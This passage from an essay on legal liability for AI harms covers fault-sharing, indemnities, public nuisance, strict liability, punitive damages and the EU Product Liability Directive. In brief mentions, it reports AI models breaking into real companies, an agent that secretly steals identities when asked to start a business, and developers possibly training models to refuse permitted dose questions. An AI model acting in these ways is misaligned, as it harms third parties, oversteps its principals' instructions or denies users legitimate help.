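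Owing only a small share of the loss can also weaken a developer's incentive to take care. Suppose the skipped medical tests would have cost $2 million and prevented ten overdoses like this one, or $10 million of harm. Under several liability, the developer expects to pay 15 percent of that, or $1.5 million, so skipping the tests saves money. If the solvent companies split the clinic's share, the developer expects to pay $3 million, so testing is cheaper. This problem arises only because the integrator and clinic were careless too. If they had taken proper care and overdoses still occurred, the developer would be the only company at fault and would owe the whole loss.

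### The criminal's share

In the ransomware case, one contributor, the criminal, acted deliberately, and nobody will ever collect from them. Suppose the family does identify the model and wins $1 million, and the jury assigns 70 percent of the blame to the criminal, 20 percent to the hospital and 10 percent to the developer.

Arizona juries can assign a share of the fault to a deliberate wrongdoer, and careless defendants do not have to cover that share, so the developer would pay $100,000. California applies the same rule to compensation for pain and suffering, but a careless defendant can still owe all the financial losses. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man was attacked outside a bar. The jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to his attacker and 20 percent to the bar, and the bar owed only 20 percent of his compensation for pain and suffering.

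Florida's Supreme Court refused to let juries make this comparison in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where a gunman had shot a man in a Wal-Mart car park. It reasoned that a business with a duty to guard against crime should not pay less because the crime occurred. Under that rule, the hospital and the developer would have to cover the whole $1 million. The Restatement reaches a similar result by letting the jury give the criminal a share but making anyone who carelessly failed to protect the victim from that specific crime liable for the criminal's share as well as their own. The developer could then owe $800,000.

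Florida's rule could matter a great deal to Vandana Joshi, who is suing both OpenAI and the man accused of killing her husband. In 2023 the state legislature told juries to consider the criminal's fault in suits against owners and managers of property. An AI developer is neither, so Joshi can argue that the older rule still applies to her claim.

The Florida approach is hard on a developer that was only slightly careless. Arizona's has the opposite defect, because a careless company pays less when the criminal is more vicious. Juries can correct for this, sometimes drastically. In *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix* (1998), an emergency operator gave too low a priority to a call from a woman whose former boyfriend had threatened her. The former boyfriend then killed her and another man. The jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to the city and 25 percent to the killer, and Arizona's Supreme Court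 let that stand.

### What the contracts move

Companies can rearrange these shares among themselves by contract. They can use indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, and liability caps, which limit what one party to a contract can owe the other. Under OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, customers promised to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the applications they built. OpenAI promised to indemnify customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, but made no such promise about bodily injury. With some exceptions, neither side could owe the other more than the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Developers revise their terms often and large customers negotiate their own, so the allocation depends on the terms that governed when the claim arose.

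If the developer in the clinic case used terms like these, it could pay the patient $300,000 and then demand the money back from the integrator, whose dosing assistant is an application built on the model. If the integrator paid the patient instead and sued the developer for contribution, the developer would invoke the cap, which might be $40,000 for a small customer. The integrator has a good defense to the indemnity claim, because many American courts will not make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly says so. The indemnity would also be worth nothing if the integrator were bankrupt.

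None of this reduces what the patient can recover, because a contract binds only the people who make it and she never agreed to the developer's terms. The same is true of people whom a chatbot user attacks. The user, who did agree to the terms, is in a weaker position. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 limited its liability to $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. American states differ over whether such a clause can cover negligence that causes injury, but most will not enforce one against gross negligence. In England, a 1977 statute stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

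Licences for downloadable models usually give the integrator even less protection. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-20b under the widely used Apache licence, which disclaims warranties and most liability and provides no indemnity.

### Lead paint and opioids

Some harms involve so many victims and so many companies that it makes no sense for any one victim to sue a company for its share of the loss. Governments have tried to recover for these harms through public nuisance, an old tort that covers unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the hazard or paying for its removal. A government that seeks abatement does not have to show which company harmed each victim.

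Ten Californian cities and counties used this tort to sue three companies over lead paint in old houses. A trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make the houses safe. In *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld liability for houses built before 1951, because the companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. One company had given children a colouring book in which its "Dutch Boy" used white lead to brighten a playroom.

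The companies argued that painters, architects and neglectful landlords stood between a 1930s advertisement and a poisoned child. The court thought the connection fairly short, because the advertising had persuaded the people who applied the paint. The companies' lack of control over the houses did not matter, since they had helped to create the hazard. Nobody had to show whose paint was on which wall, because the companies' wrong was promoting the paint rather than selling it. The California Court of Appeal accepted even "a very minor force" as a substantial factor, though not an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" one.

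The judges required evidence of causation. They reversed the order for houses built after 1950 because they found no promotion of indoor lead paint after that date, and would not assume that the earlier advertisements had remained effective for another thirty years. But for the older houses, they held each company jointly and severally liable for the whole hazard because the companies had not shown how to divide it. The state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2018, according to an update to Neltner's (2017) *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals*. The companies settled for $305 million the next year.

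Oklahoma's judges rejected nearly every part of this reasoning. Johnson & Johnson had sold about 3 percent of the state's prescription opioids. A trial judge ordered it to pay $465 million for one year of treatment and prevention programmes, without reducing the sum to reflect its market share or the $355 million that two other manufacturers had paid to settle. In the Supreme Court of Oklahoma's *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), Justice Winchester reversed the award for three reasons:

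- **Public right.** A public right concerns something indivisible that everyone shares, such as air, water or a road. Many individual injuries do not add up to one.
- **Control.** The company had no control over the drugs once it sold them. Wholesalers, pharmacies, doctors and patients all came afterwards, so the harm was "several times removed" from the manufacturer, which could not end it.
- **Time.** Nuisance claims avoid the usual deadlines for suing, so a manufacturer could remain liable forever.

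The Supreme Court of Oklahoma also held that manufacturers have no general duty to monitor how people use a product after its sale. This reasoning protects a developer that releases downloadable weights much better than one that hosts its model and so keeps control of it.

Two Ohio counties won a $650 million judgment against Walgreens, CVS and Walmart for filling opioid prescriptions without adequate checks. In *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024), Justice Deters wrote for the Supreme Court of Ohio that the state's product liability statute had abolished every common-law nuisance claim arising from the sale of a product, whatever remedy the plaintiff wanted. The court did not discuss control or remoteness. Two justices would have allowed claims for money to abate the nuisance. A federal appeals court then vacated the judgment, according to Mealey's *6th Circuit Vacates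 $650M Judgment* (2025).

The statute in the Ohio decision defines a product as tangible personal property. An AI developer that tries to escape product liability by arguing that its hosted model is a service may therefore give up the statute's protection against nuisance claims.

### A power company's share of the world's emissions

Climate suits test how small a contributor's share of a loss can be and still lead to liability. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, owns a house below a glacial lake that is growing as the glacier melts. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company, for part of the cost of protecting the house from a flood. He first claimed 0.47 percent of the cost, based on RWE's estimated share of global greenhouse gas emissions, and later reduced this to 0.38 percent, according to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*.

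Saul Luciano Lliuya lost his case against RWE on 28 May 2025, but the court accepted his main legal argument. According to the court's press release, translated in EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), a large emitter may have to prevent a threat to someone's property. If the emitter definitively refuses, a court can declare that it must bear the costs in proportion to its share of emissions.

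RWE said its contribution was too small to matter. *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (2025), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, gives the company's share as 0.38 percent of industrial carbon dioxide emissions or 0.24 percent of all carbon dioxide emissions. The lower court had considered this share insignificant. The judges in Hamm compared RWE with other emitters and found it among the largest in the world. This comparison also explains why an ordinary motorist would not be liable. The judges thought RWE could have foreseen global warming by the mid-1960s, and they rejected the defence that German authorities had permitted its power plants.

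The claim failed because the threat to this particular house was too slight. Court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within thirty years below 1 percent, and expected little damage if one did. Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) criticises the experts for leaving out rockfalls and for projecting from past events without allowing for further warming. It also points out that the decision does not bind other German courts.

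Proportional payment makes the court's position easier to accept. If the flood defences cost €4 million, RWE's 0.38 percent share would be €15,200. Under the Californian rule for lead paint, RWE could have owed the full €4 million and had to recover the rest from the world's other emitters. The division is unusually simple because carbon dioxide mixes in the atmosphere, so a tonne from RWE does the same damage as a tonne from anyone else.

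American climate suits have not yet reached the question of how to divide a loss. On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard *Suncor v. Boulder*, in which a Colorado city and county are suing oil companies for public nuisance and trespass, among other claims (TLBlog, *Cert Grant in Climate Case*, 2026). The justices are considering whether federal law bars such claims and whether they have jurisdiction, according to Ballotpedia's *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. They therefore need not decide whether a small share of emissions counts as a cause.

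The US Supreme Court's ruling on Boulder's climate suit against oil companies could determine the fate of more than two dozen similar suits (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). Some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome open. Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box* reports that the justices worried about almost limitless litigation but struggled to distinguish these suits from those over tobacco and opioids. They would probably find it no easier to distinguish a suit over AI.

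On 2 November, an Oregon judge let a similar suit proceed, denying all but one of more than twenty motions to dismiss. Multnomah County is seeking more than $51 billion from fossil fuel companies and trade associations for harms including the 2021 heatwave (Multnomah County, 2026). The ruling brings the case closer to trial (OPB, *Multnomah County’s billion-dollar climate accountability lawsuit a step closer to trial*, 2026), but the county has yet to prove what any company contributed.

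### When a contribution is too small

Section 36 of the third Restatement excuses a trivial contribution only if the harm would have happened without it. Suppose three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a cliff, and it rolls over. Any two of them would have been enough, so none is a but-for cause, but the Restatement treats all three as causes under section 27, the exception that covers the two fires. If a fourth person had rested one finger on the car, section 36 would excuse him. It would not excuse him if his finger had supplied the last bit of force needed, because the car would then have stayed put without him.

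An AI developer could rely on section 36 only where the harm would have happened without its contribution. The section sets no percentage below which a contribution is trivial. A court that compared a 0.24 percent share with total emissions might call it trivial, but the judges in Hamm compared it with what others had emitted and did not consider it trivial. The choice of comparison would matter less for AI than for climate, because a handful of developers supply much of the market and few of them could call their share trivial under either one.

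A state might try to claim for losses from mass fraud, for example. Suppose criminals would steal $1 billion a year from a state's residents without AI and steal $1.4 billion with it, and that one developer's model accounts for a fifth of the increase. As in the chatbot example, a victim chosen at random has only a 29 percent chance of having lost money because of AI. The state doesn't have this problem, because it can sue over the total. The developer's part of the increase is $80 million. If reasonable safeguards would have prevented a quarter of that, its carelessness accounts for $20 million. A court that applied joint and several liability, as in the lead paint case, could start from the whole $400 million.

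Public nuisance is nonetheless a poor fit for fraud. Abatement money pays to remove a hazard, not to repay victims. Oklahoma's judges would treat thousands of thefts as separate private injuries. California's law is broader, but its definition of nuisance centres on health, offence to the senses and the use of property. The lead paint decision also relied on the fact that the companies had promoted a use they knew was dangerous, and the court distinguished gun makers that had not. That reasoning might apply to a company that advertised a voice-cloning model for impersonating people's relatives, but most developers advertise lawful uses. A consumer protection suit, like the one Florida's attorney general has brought against OpenAI, avoids several of these difficulties.

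Polluted information fits the idea of a public right better. If false AI-generated pages make search results less reliable, they do so for everybody. But each contributor's share of the harm is hard to measure, because text has no standard unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide. One invented drug dose that thousands of websites repeat may do more damage than a million dull product descriptions. People also published falsehoods long before AI, so a court would need to estimate how reliable the information would have been without it. And the First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech, as the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a law against lying about military medals.

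A narrower claim would be more likely to succeed. Suppose AI agents flood a county's emergency line with false reports until real callers can't get through. The county could identify the line as the shared resource, count the false reports from each hosted model, and calculate the cost of restoring service. A court could then divide that cost, though the county would still have to prove that a developer's carelessness let the flood happen.

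## Strict liability for dangerous AI development

American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, which means a victim does not have to prove carelessness. Some scholars and campaigners want courts or legislatures to treat the development of the most capable AI models the same way.

### The test for an abnormally dangerous activity

Under section 20 of the third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

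- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger as examples of dangers subject to strict liability. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* adds nuclear waste, which stays hazardous however carefully people handle it.

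AI developers have good arguments on both conditions. "Everyone involved" includes integrators and users. In the clinic case, better testing by the integrator and a check by the doctor would have made an overdose unlikely, so the remaining risk may not be "highly significant". Criminals do not take reasonable care, but courts have generally refused to treat selling a product as abnormally dangerous when the danger comes from misuse. Oregon's highest court ruled this way in a handgun case that Ramakrishnan cites, *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985).

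Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon. That may already be hard, because an official comment to section 20 treats electric wires and gas mains as common if they run through the whole community, even if a single company operates them. Few companies train the most capable models, but their products are similarly widespread. A legislature can avoid this problem by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous.

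### What the plaintiff still has to prove

Strict liability removes the need to prove careless-aspect causation. The plaintiff must show that the dangerous activity caused the harm, but not that more care would have prevented it. This matters most when the missing precaution would have made only a small difference. In the earlier example of a devastating cyberattack, the missing safeguard had only a one-in-six chance of preventing the attack, so a negligence claim would probably fail. If the attacker could not have succeeded without the model, a strict liability claim would not fail for this reason.

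Strict liability could also help in the example of three models with different safeguards. There was a 56 percent chance that the criminal had used the third model, but only a 44 percent chance that its developer's carelessness had caused the harm. Under strict liability, 56 percent is enough in principle, though judges who distrust bare statistics might still reject the claim. Strict liability does not help the family in the ransomware case as long as four models are equally likely to have been used.

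Strict liability is also limited in scope. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), a company was blasting a logging road in Washington state, about two and a quarter miles from a mink farm. The noise and vibration frightened the mother mink, which killed their young. The trial judge awarded the farmer damages without proof of carelessness, but the state's Supreme Court reversed. Blasting is abnormally dangerous because it can throw debris and shake buildings apart, and the farmer's loss came from the animals' fright instead.

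This creates a difficulty for plaintiffs suing AI developers. The easiest way to persuade a judge that AI development is abnormally dangerous is to cite man-made pathogens and attacks on power grids. But if those are the risks that justify strict liability, an overdose of a common drug seems to fall outside them, as the death of the mink did.

Strict liability can cover harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable, because the risk of explosion is what makes storing explosives dangerous. A developer whose model weights are stolen would be in a similar position, while one that sells access to its model is closer to a gun maker.

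### Weil's case against relying on negligence

Weil, the law professor who argued that careless-aspect causation would defeat many deserving claims, also thinks negligence law misses some AI failures. His July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, as quoted by Ramakrishnan, refers to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If no known precaution would have prevented an injury, a jury cannot blame the developer for omitting one. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) likewise argues that AI can "go rogue" despite every available precaution, unlike dynamite, which is dangerous in predictable ways.

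The break-ins of summer 2026 only partly support this premise. Training had not reliably stopped the models from attacking real companies, but Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the models had been cut off from the internet as intended. A careful company may still be able to contain a failure that nobody can train out of a model.

Weil's next premise in *The case for AI liability* (2025) is that courts in negligence cases seldom question the decision to undertake an activity. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, he points out, courts consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. He expects them to be just as narrow with AI, examining whether the developer used established safety practices but not whether it should have built the model.

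Ramakrishnan replies, relying on *Lance v. Wyeth*, that releasing a model can itself be careless. English law has a similar principle. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a woman was hit in the road by a ball from a cricket ground. She lost because the risk was so small, but Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there. Judges do not treat ordinary driving as careless in itself because society accepts its risks. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable acceptance of AI models that steal or encourage a teenager's suicide, and doubts that jurors would care whether a bad decision was about doing an activity or about how carefully to do it.

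Ramakrishnan is right about a plainly reckless release. Weil's point is stronger for less dramatic decisions, such as training a model somewhat more capable than the last one, where a jury would struggle to decide how much capability was too much. Ramakrishnan also thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or did not breach one. Such rulings would stop a jury from considering the release.

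### Punitive damages for uninsurable risks

Strict liability cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe that leaves no working courts or costs far more than the company owns. Weil would make developers pay for these uninsurable risks in advance by adding punitive damages when a smaller, related accident happens. Punitive damages are payments beyond compensation, and courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct.

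Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related accident that costs $10 million. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $50 million. To make the developer bear that expected loss through liability for the smaller accident, a court would have to award $5 billion in punitive damages whenever the accident happened, because a 1 in 100 chance of paying $5 billion also has an expected cost of $50 million.

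Those punitive damages would be 500 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil would have courts punish developers for harm that has not happened to anyone. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current law "greatly limits" punitive damages. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not override the constitutional limits.

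The plan also depends on small accidents coming before large ones. Weil concedes that liability can deter only those large incidents that are "associated with small incidents that are more likely". A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would cause no small incidents first.

A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose a $1 million filter would halve the number of small accidents but leave the catastrophic risk unchanged, while $10 million of better training would halve both. A developer facing ordinary punitive damages would buy the filter. Weil recognises this danger, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. In this example the filter is the most cost-effective precaution, so the court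 would award nothing for the catastrophic risk. Buying the filter would no longer reduce the developer's punitive damages, but the developer would still have little reason to pay for the better training.

Chen and Hua reach a similar conclusion in an economic model published in *The Economic Journal*. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can increase social welfare because it discourages them from giving AI too much autonomy. But when companies can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best outcome, and regulation can do better.

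Large punitive awards would also give developers more reason not to investigate whether their models cause harm. Ramakrishnan expects this problem to remain under strict liability because proof that a developer knew of a danger can still raise punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, though such proof matters less when the developer pays regardless of fault. Evidence that the model causes harm also becomes more costly when the developer cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful. Under Weil's plan, an internal report connecting a small accident with a possible catastrophe could cost the developer billions.

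### Misuse and unpaid benefits

Ramakrishnan's broadest objection is that strict liability would cover harm for which hardly anyone would blame the developer. In one example, a model teaches a beginner to code so well that he can break into someone's crypto wallet. In another, a university carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The university may deserve to pay, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay unless the developer had reason to distrust the university.

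Strict liability can also discourage useful work, because developers would pay for all the harm their models do but earn only part of the benefit. Suppose answering questions about safe doses is worth $10 million to patients and causes $2 million of harm despite all reasonable care, but earns the developer $1 million. Under negligence, the developer has no reason to stop. Under strict liability, it loses $1 million by continuing, so it may train the model to refuse.

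*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the central policy problem of frontier AI. Weil also proposes subsidising the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether its model answers questions about doses, since the developer could take the money and still make the model refuse. Only a subsidy for answering those questions would help, and no government is likely to administer thousands of such specific subsidies.

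The objection has force, but it is weaker for harm to bystanders than for harm to users. Weil argues that injured users can at least move to a competitor, while bystanders have no such influence. Courts also impose strict liability for blasting, even though it benefits people who use the new road without paying the blasting company.

Strict liability could instead apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, and not to ones like sending emails efficiently. Ramakrishnan objects that many capabilities lie between these extremes. The ability to find flaws in complex software, for example, can help attackers or defenders, and classifying it requires the same weighing of risks and benefits as a negligence case. Legislatures could draw some of these lines in advance, as they do for explosives, but they would need to move them as models and defences improved.

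### When the company cannot pay

Strict liability gives weaker incentives when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The cautious release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the more profitable release has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Either accident would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the cautious release. Under a negligence rule, caution might persuade a jury to find for the company and save it from bankruptcy.

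Another of Ramakrishnan's examples also exposes a limit of negligence. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and can reduce that chance at three different prices. Assume that a jury would excuse a company that had taken at least the advanced precautions. The expected costs, including the precautions themselves, would then be:

| Precautions | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to company, strict liability | Cost to company, negligence | Cost to society |
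|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

The company chooses basic precautions under strict liability and advanced ones under negligence, so Ramakrishnan's objection holds here. But comprehensive precautions are by far the best for society, and neither rule makes them worth buying for the company. Even with no precautions, its expected loss is only 2 percent of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it will not spend $200 million on them. If juries required comprehensive precautions, the company would go back to the basic ones.

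Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with this problem. Under his plan, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the required cover grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer covering the full $200 billion would charge a developer much less if it took the comprehensive precautions, but no insurer is likely to offer that much cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophes, with a limit on what the developer owes and no liability for anyone else. Congress set up a similar system for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability and makes the industry share the cost of a major accident. A cap makes insurance possible, but developers do not pay for losses above it.

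### Other critics and compromises

In an abstract reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Geistfeld argues that supporters of strict liability for AI businesses overlook how much it would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. He and Ramakrishnan are the reporters, or principal drafters, of the institute's project on AI liability, so their doubts could carry weight with judges.

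Other critics object to broad liability in general, arguing that the expansion of product liability in the twentieth century made large companies targets regardless of how much harm they had done. But *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay by one such critic, grants that consumers have little or no power to negotiate the disclaimers in software contracts. Desai argues in favor of strict liability in *‘Strict liability’*, saying it would move risk from the public to the companies hoping to get rich from AI.

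Some scholars would use strict liability only for certain harms. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a federal compensation scheme for physical injuries, modelled on workers' compensation. Injured people would receive scheduled payments without proving fault but would lose their state tort claims. He would keep ordinary tort and fiduciary law for financial and legal AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also want different rules for different kinds of harm. Mixed rules are less simple than a single rule, but they suit a technology that gives advice on subjects as different as drug doses and hacking.

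Legislators are also considering wider liability. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

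In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a strict liability bill that any state could adopt. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and that develop or control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. A catastrophe means any of the following:

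- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries count if they come from a single event, or if one developer's models cause them within any twelve-month period. The developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own.

Under the bill, all the frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, and could then divide the cost according to their causal contributions. The bill excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote for a reasonable jury to call it a proximate cause. For downloadable weights, it specifies strict liability for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release. It is unclear whether this provision adds to the general rule or limits it. If it is a limit, developers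 that publish their weights would have a defence that developers of hosted models do not.

Integrators, deployers, cloud providers, universities and end users would not be liable under the bill unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer. Victims could still sue them under existing law. The bill also voids contracts that make other companies indemnify a frontier developer for this liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies this by arguing that smaller companies can do little to test or repair the underlying model. That is often true, but the exemption also protects an integrator that carelessly removed a safeguard. The developer could seek contribution under the bill only from other frontier developers.

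The bill's high thresholds address much of Ramakrishnan's objection about everyday misuse, but they limit the bill to the cases where developers are most likely to go bankrupt. The largest developers could probably pay for a $1 billion accident, but not for a $1 trillion one. Weil's plan addresses this problem with mandatory insurance and punitive damages after near misses, but the bill includes neither.

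### The running cases under each rule

Weil also helped design a narrower bill, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. It would make a developer liable if its AI did something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities instead.

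The rules lead to these results in the clinic and ransomware cases:

| Rule | Clinic case | Ransomware case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The patient must prove that better testing would have prevented the overdose | The family must identify the model and prove that its developer's carelessness mattered |
| Section 20 | The risk is probably too ordinary, and the overdose may fall outside the scope of liability | The danger comes from misuse, and the family must still identify the model |
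| Rhode Island bill | The developer escapes if the integrator could have foreseen the error | The developer escapes because the criminal intended the attack |
| Model bill | One overdose is not a catastrophe | One death is not enough, though disruption of the hospital might be |

Under the model bill's twelve-month rule, the clinic patient would apparently qualify if the developer's models had seriously injured 499 other people in the same year, even if those injuries had nothing to do with dosing. But she would have to prove what caused all 500 injuries. The ransomware family could qualify if a single hospital counts as critical infrastructure, which is doubtful. Even then, the family would have to prove which model the criminal used, because the four possible developers are rivals and not contributors to one model.

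## Statutes that change the proof of causation

Under strict liability, the clinic patient would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to prove what caused her overdose. A legislature can lighten that burden too, as the European Union has done for products that enter its market after 8 December 2026. Courts there will sometimes have to presume that a product was defective, that the defect caused the injury, or both.

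### Software as a product in Europe

The new rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive, and each member state must implement it through its own law. Article 4 defines "product" to include software, which settles a question that still divides American courts. According to the preamble, this covers software whether a company hosts it or a customer installs it.

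A manufacturer must compensate anyone injured by its defective product, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. Under article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider how people could foreseeably use the product, what other products it would connect to, and whether it can keep learning after release.

Careless-aspect causation is therefore no longer required. The patient has to prove only that the defect caused her injury, not the three steps that earlier came to 45 percent.

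### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under article 8, the integrator is liable as the manufacturer of the dosing assistant. The developer is also liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. A component can be intangible and merely connected to the product, so a model that the assistant accesses through an API should qualify. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue whoever imported the model or acts as the developer's authorised representative.

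Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also alters the hazard or increases the risk. This produces an odd result for downloadable models. Developers know that people train away safeguards, and a thorough risk assessment will mention it. A company that trains away the safeguards and redistributes the model might then not count as a manufacturer, unless it puts its own name on the model.

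The directive defines "control" broadly. It includes modifications that the manufacturer performs or authorises, and it lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that fine-tunes a customer's copy on its own servers arguably performs the modification itself. The American component-parts rule is more favourable to such a developer, because providing technical services alone does not make it a participant in the integrator's design.

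### The clinic case under articles 9 and 10

Suppose the clinic is in Germany, and both the model and the assistant entered the market after the start date. The patient begins with article 9. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her records and a doctor's opinion that the dose was several times too high, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a company may have to compile technical evidence in an understandable form rather than just hand over files.

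She then has to establish a defect. Article 10 requires the court to presume one in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury.

The presumption about disclosure doesn't cover tests the developer never ran, because there are no results to disclose. That developer is better off than a competitor that ran the tests and hides the results. The presumption about safety rules helps her mainly against the integrator, because dosing software is normally subject to the European rules for medical devices. Her best route is the presumption about obvious malfunctions. Recommending several times the safe dose is an obvious malfunction of a dosing assistant, but to succeed against the developer, she must show that the model itself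 malfunctioned. Her expert could do this by running the original model on her test results.

Once the claimant has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury as long as the injury is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". An overdose injury plainly meets this test when the defect is a fault that produces overdoses. It is less clear whether a defect counts as established when the court has only presumed it, but article 10 does not rule this out.

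If these routes fail, the patient can rely on article 10(4). The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if she faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, despite disclosure, and shows that they are likely. The preamble gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Suppose the developer deleted the original model long ago, and experts think it 60 percent likely that the fault was there before the fine-tuning. An Irish court asks what is more likely than not, so it would hardly need a presumption. A German judge normally has to be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt, and 60 percent falls well short of that. The directive does not define "likely", but if it means more likely than not, article 10(4) would help the patient far more in Germany than in Ireland.

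The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. If the developer tests a preserved copy of the model and finds hardly any dangerous doses in its output, a court should conclude that fine-tuning created the fault. The developer might also show that her illness would have caused the same injury at a proper dose.

The developer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the doctor. Under article 13 of the directive, the patient's own fault can reduce a manufacturer's liability, but a third party's act or omission does not. Article 12 makes the developer and the integrator jointly and severally liable. In the earlier example of a $1 million loss and a bankrupt clinic, the developer could therefore owe the whole sum, compared with $150,000 in Arizona. It would then have to recover what it could from the integrator under national law.

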